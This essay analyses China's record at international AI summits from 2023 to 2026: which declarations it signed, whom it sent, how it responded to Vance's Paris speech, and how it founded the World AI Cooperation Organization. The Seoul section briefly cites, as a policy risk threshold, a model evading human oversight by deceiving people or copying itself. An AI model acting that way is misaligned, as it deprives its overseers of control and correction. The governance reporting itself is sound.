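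Vance then said that some "authoritarian regimes" had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He compared their offers to the subsidised security cameras and 5G equipment already on the market, and warned that partnership with such governments "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but most listeners would have understood the reference. Zhang was probably in the hall, though no account describes his reaction.

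The closest thing to an official explanation came a year later, when the White House science adviser, Kratsios (2026), said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that Vance had sought to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". This is a fair account of Vance's speech, but it does little to explain the refusal to sign, since the statement contains so little about safety.

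### Beijing's reply

When AFP asked Guo at the 12 February briefing to respond to Vance and to the American refusal, he mentioned neither. He said China took "the safety and security of AI seriously", favoured open-source technology and had helped developing countries. He repeated his earlier complaint about ideological lines and national security, and objected to politicising trade and technology.

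This was mild compared with Guo's answers on other subjects at the same briefing. When another reporter asked about tariffs, he said the United States had "severely" violated the rules of the World Trade Organization, and on the origins of Covid-19 he told it to "take a hard look at itself". On AI, he seems to have preferred not to spell out a contrast that was already clear from the list of signatories. He said China's signature showed its "positive attitude" towards the development and global governance of AI.

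### Cooperation, or a cheap gain?

Some of the press took the signature at face value. Table.Media's *AI summit in Paris* (2025) reported that China "shows signs of cooperation". An Associated Press story, published in the Los Angeles Times as *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, called the signature a "surprise move" given China's human rights record. The surprise seems misplaced, because China had already accepted rights language in 2024 and the Paris wording required little.

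Safety experts who criticised the text gave the best grounds for a more sceptical view, although they were criticising the French organisers, not China. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the leaked draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes" and had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Governments had agreed in Seoul to work on defining the level at which risks from advanced models would become severe, with proposals to follow before the French summit, but the Paris statement does not take this up. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

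The Oxford scholars, by contrast, welcomed the shift from "existential threats" to human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, called the public-interest platform "promising" and the energy observatory an "important step forward", but asked for stronger efforts against systemic risks.

The omissions were convenient for China because the statement placed no demands on DeepSeek and its rivals, as risk thresholds or outside testing would have. China also gained a mention of its conference, support for the UN and a place among the signatories when the United States did not sign. The statement's warning against market concentration applied mainly to American companies. An analysis published by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, concluded that the AI giants "should not be particularly pleased" with the outcome.

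The statement was non-binding, but that cannot fully explain why China signed it. It would not have bound the United States either, and Washington had signed similar declarations at earlier summits. China agreed with the text's emphasis on the UN, open models and help for developing countries, and the Trump administration did not. China's signature is reasonable evidence of that agreement, but very weak evidence that it would accept limits on its own AI, because the statement did not propose any.

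## How does Paris fit China's record at AI summits from 2023 to 2026?

China attended all four summits in the series that began at Bletchley Park, but it is known to have sent someone more senior than a vice minister only to Paris. It signed the broad declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but not a more specific statement in Seoul. From July 2025, its premier and then its president also used the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to launch a China-led international organisation.

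| Meeting | China's representative | Did China sign? | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Yes | 27 countries, including the US and UK, and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Government delegation, rank unknown | No | 27 countries, including the US and UK, and the EU |
| Seoul (military AI), September 2024 | Delegation, rank unknown | No | Some of the nearly 100 countries present |
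| Paris, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier and special representative | Yes | About 60 countries, but not the US or UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Chen Jiachang, vice minister of science and technology | Yes | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US and UK |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | None reported | No | Six countries, but not the US or UK |

### Bletchley Park

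Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reported that Liz Truss, a former British prime minister, had criticised the decision by her successor, Rishi Sunak, to invite China to Bletchley. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

On 1 November 2023, Wu Zhaohui shared the stage at the opening plenary with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and China and the United States both joined the Bletchley Declaration that day. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories called on developers to submit their most advanced models for safety testing.

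It is less clear whether China took part in the second day. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said that "like-minded countries" would work together in some sessions, so "it might not be appropriate for China to join". The Japan Times reported that Britain left China off its list of participants for that day's ministerial meeting, and that Wu was absent from the official handshakes and group photograph. His ministry announced a day later that he had attended the meeting. In Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), a Chinese security scholar accused Western countries of forming a "small circle" against China.

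### Wu's message and Zhang's

According to published summaries of their remarks, Wu at Bletchley and Zhang in Paris both promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative and called for AI "for good" and for international cooperation. The initiative was only two weeks old when Wu spoke.

The Bletchley readout has more about risk than the Paris one. In Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the Chinese delegation urged countries to "strengthen technology risk management and control" and offered more exchanges on the governance of AI safety. The delegation also asked for better representation of developing countries. Only the French Treasury's brief attributed that request to Zhang in Paris.

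Wu was also blunter than Zhang was in his published remarks. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Henshall that two of Wu's remarks hinted at tension with Washington. Wu defended the open release of AI models and said that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology". Drexel took the second remark as a reference to American limits on chip exports, which the US had tightened on 17 October.

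The difference between Wu's speech and Zhang's is weak evidence that Beijing had lost interest in AI's dangers by 2025. The two meetings had different agendas, and any delegate would have adjusted to them. The records are also unequal, because Wu's ministry published his speech on its website and only summaries of Zhang's are known.

China's position on who should make the rules hardly changed. At Bletchley it offered to help build "a governance framework with broad consensus". The foreign ministry used nearly the same words when it announced Zhang's trip, as did Xi in July 2026.

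### The Seoul statement and the military blueprint

According to CSIS, Britain and South Korea used the Bletchley guest list for the Seoul summit and invited China only to the ministerial meeting. This somewhat supports Beijing's claim that Wu had attended the ministerial meeting at Bletchley. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired an online session for leaders on 21 May 2024, and ministers met in person the next day.

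China took part in the ministers' discussions but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The ministers who signed promised to work out when a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" without safeguards. Their examples were a model that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. This was the most concrete commitment on dangerous AI that governments had yet made at these summits.

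Neither government explained why China stayed out. Beijing may have disliked the prospect of thresholds for its own developers, or it may not have wanted to endorse the work of a group that had kept it out of the leaders' session. Earlier that month, Xi had told Macron that China was willing to take part in the next summit, so Beijing had not turned against the summits themselves. And although the Chinese government stayed out, at least one Chinese firm was among the 16 companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments the day before.

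China also declined to sign the "Blueprint for Action" at a separate summit on military AI, held in Seoul in September 2024. The headline of an AFP report in Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), overstates the document, which was non-binding and set no penalties. Its supporters called it essential to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately comment. The refusal shows that China does not sign every non-binding text on AI, but it is weak evidence that Beijing rejected the principle of human control, since China's own Initiative calls for AI to remain under human control.

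### What was different about Paris

France treated China better than the previous hosts had. Wu was missing from the group photograph at Bletchley, and China had no place in the leaders' session at Seoul. In Paris, Zhang dined with heads of government at the Élysée and posed with them afterwards. This may partly explain why China sent a more senior official, since Beijing had little reason to send a vice premier to a summit that offered only a seat among ministers.

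The text was also easier for China to accept because it required nothing of Chinese developers. China gained better standing at the summit and a more favorable text at the same time, so Paris alone cannot show which mattered more to Beijing.

### Li Qiang's proposal

Premier Li Qiang opened the WAIC in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, five months after Zhang had promoted it in Paris. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), Li said China wanted to set up a world AI cooperation organisation to support "open, inclusive and equitable" development and governance.

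In the following year, no country formally announced its membership of the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Reuters. In June 2026 Chinese officials were still "stepping up preparations", according to CGAIG's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), a notice from a research centre at Fudan University.

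### New Delhi

China went back to sending a vice minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, to the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Chen spoke at the plenary on 19 February and, according to Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance (I-AIIG, 2026), presented Xi's Initiative and China's achievements in AI. Chen also said that AI brought risks and challenges.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* (2025) reported that India had formally invited China and described this as a sign of easing tension between the two countries. India's consul general in Shanghai, quoted by NDTV, linked China's acceptance to Modi's visit to China in August 2025 and cited "growing positive momentum" in relations. This is an Indian diplomat's interpretation, and no Chinese explanation is on record.

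If relations were improving, China's decision to send only a vice minister needs explaining, especially as more than 20 heads of state attended. The timing may be part of the reason. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes one participant calling Chinese participation "almost nonexistent" and attributes this to the overlap with Chinese New Year. The holiday would explain empty stands and missing company executives better than the absence of a vice premier, since one senior official could still have travelled.

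The New Delhi Declaration did not divide governments as the Paris statement had. Fortune (2026) reported that both the United States and China endorsed it when it was released on 21 February. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, lists Britain among the 88 countries and international organisations that adopted it, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The declaration, another non-binding text, covers access to AI resources, economic growth and trusted systems.

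Much of the New Delhi declaration would have suited Zhang. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the official text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, opens with the participants' belief that AI's promise is best realised when "its benefits are shared by humanity". The Trump administration and the British government both accepted this a year after refusing to sign in Paris. The Paris split over signing declarations about inclusive AI therefore did not last.

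### Xi Jinping in Shanghai

Xi attended the WAIC in person for the first time on 17 July 2026 (Vaid, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, 2026). He said that AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country, according to *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026).

The fullest English account of the speech is CGAIG's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), a translated report from the state broadcaster CCTV. Xi asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. He also asked how ethics rules could adapt and how everyone could benefit from AI while the divide between countries widened. He then made promises to developing countries for the next five years:

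- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars
- AI application centres with regional bodies including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI

These are more specific than anything in the readouts of Zhang's speech, and an outsider could check in 2031 whether China has kept them.

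Xi was also more direct about AI's dangers. Sun (2026), in *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo*, quotes him as saying that countries must "ensure that AI remains under human control at all times". Sun, who coordinates AI policy at the foreign ministry, added in August that some models could reportedly attack critical infrastructure. At the conference, China released an action plan on AI ethics that covers grading and preventing risks, but CCTV's report mentions no level of risk at which a developer would have to stop.

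The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reported that the conference drew representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, over 400,000 visits and $3 billion in intended purchases. It was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. According to The Next Web, few big American technology firms took part.

### What became of the organisation

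The day before Xi spoke, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organization as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. In the 2023 Initiative, China had instead proposed discussing an AI institution within the UN. Sun still calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, and Chinese officials have not explained how the UN and the new organization would divide the work.

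The ministry reported that representatives of 29 countries signed, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. The Next Web also lists Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian members. Another eight countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). None of the members named in these accounts belongs to the G7 or the European Union. Analysts cited by The Next Web saw the body as one for developing countries outside Western frameworks.

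China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) says China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify it, a total that fits if the original 29 did not include China. China has persuaded dozens of governments to sign up, but the organisation was not yet fully operational and has no record of work to judge.

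### Zhang after Paris

Zhang does not appear in the available accounts of this diplomacy, which Li, Wang, Chen and Xi conducted. He seems to have returned to his domestic duties.

Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses deep integration of sci-tech, industrial innovation* (2026) describes Zhang's tour of Zhejiang province from 25 to 27 June 2026, when he visited makers of robots, textiles and brain-computer interfaces. He told them to expand the "AI Plus Initiative", the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy, and to speed up work on AI agents and models for particular industries. This message would also have suited his factory tours of 2023 and 2024. There is no sign that the Paris summit made him China's envoy on AI, though the record is too thin to rule out private work on AI governance.

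### The Paris Call

Macron convened governments and AI companies again on 9 November 2026, and this time China did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists six signatory countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, but none were Chinese. The United States did not sign either, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

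The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) deals directly with the most advanced models, which the 2025 Paris statement barely addressed. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating these models and managing their risks, though Stanciuc noted that they set no shared risk limits. The preamble credits earlier work by the G7, the Seoul companies and the UN Security Council, but not Xi's Initiative or the 2025 Paris statement, which China signed.

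China's absence is weak evidence of a refusal. It is unclear whether France invited Beijing, and most of the countries that signed the 2025 statement are also absent, including India, France's co-host. A refusal would be consistent with China's choice in Seoul in 2024, but nobody has reported one.

### Guest or convener?

China broadly moved from being a guest at Western-led summits to convening its own. In 2023 its vice minister was left out of the photograph in England, and in 2026 its president hosted delegations from around the world. But Paris was not the turning point, because China had launched its Initiative before Bletchley and was already inviting foreign governments to Shanghai in 2024. China also kept attending summits hosted by others, and Chen went to New Delhi seven months after Li had proposed the new organisation. The two camps also overlap, since Indonesia signed both the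 Seoul ministerial statement and the Shanghai agreement.

China attended all four summits, which counts against the rival claim that its attendance depended on the host, the invitation and the text. The rank of its representative and its decision on whether to sign did vary. The invitation helps to explain the rank, since Zhang went to the first summit that gave China a place among leaders, and Xi had made a personal promise to the host. But New Delhi shows that being invited was not enough to bring a high-ranking representative.

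The text of each declaration helps explain whether China signed it. China endorsed broad principles in Paris and New Delhi. In Seoul, it did not sign the ministers' promise to define severe risks or the military AI summit's document, which addressed nuclear weapons. Bletchley fits this pattern less well, because China signed a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm. But the Bletchley signatories asked companies to submit to testing, while the Seoul ministers committed to setting thresholds themselves.
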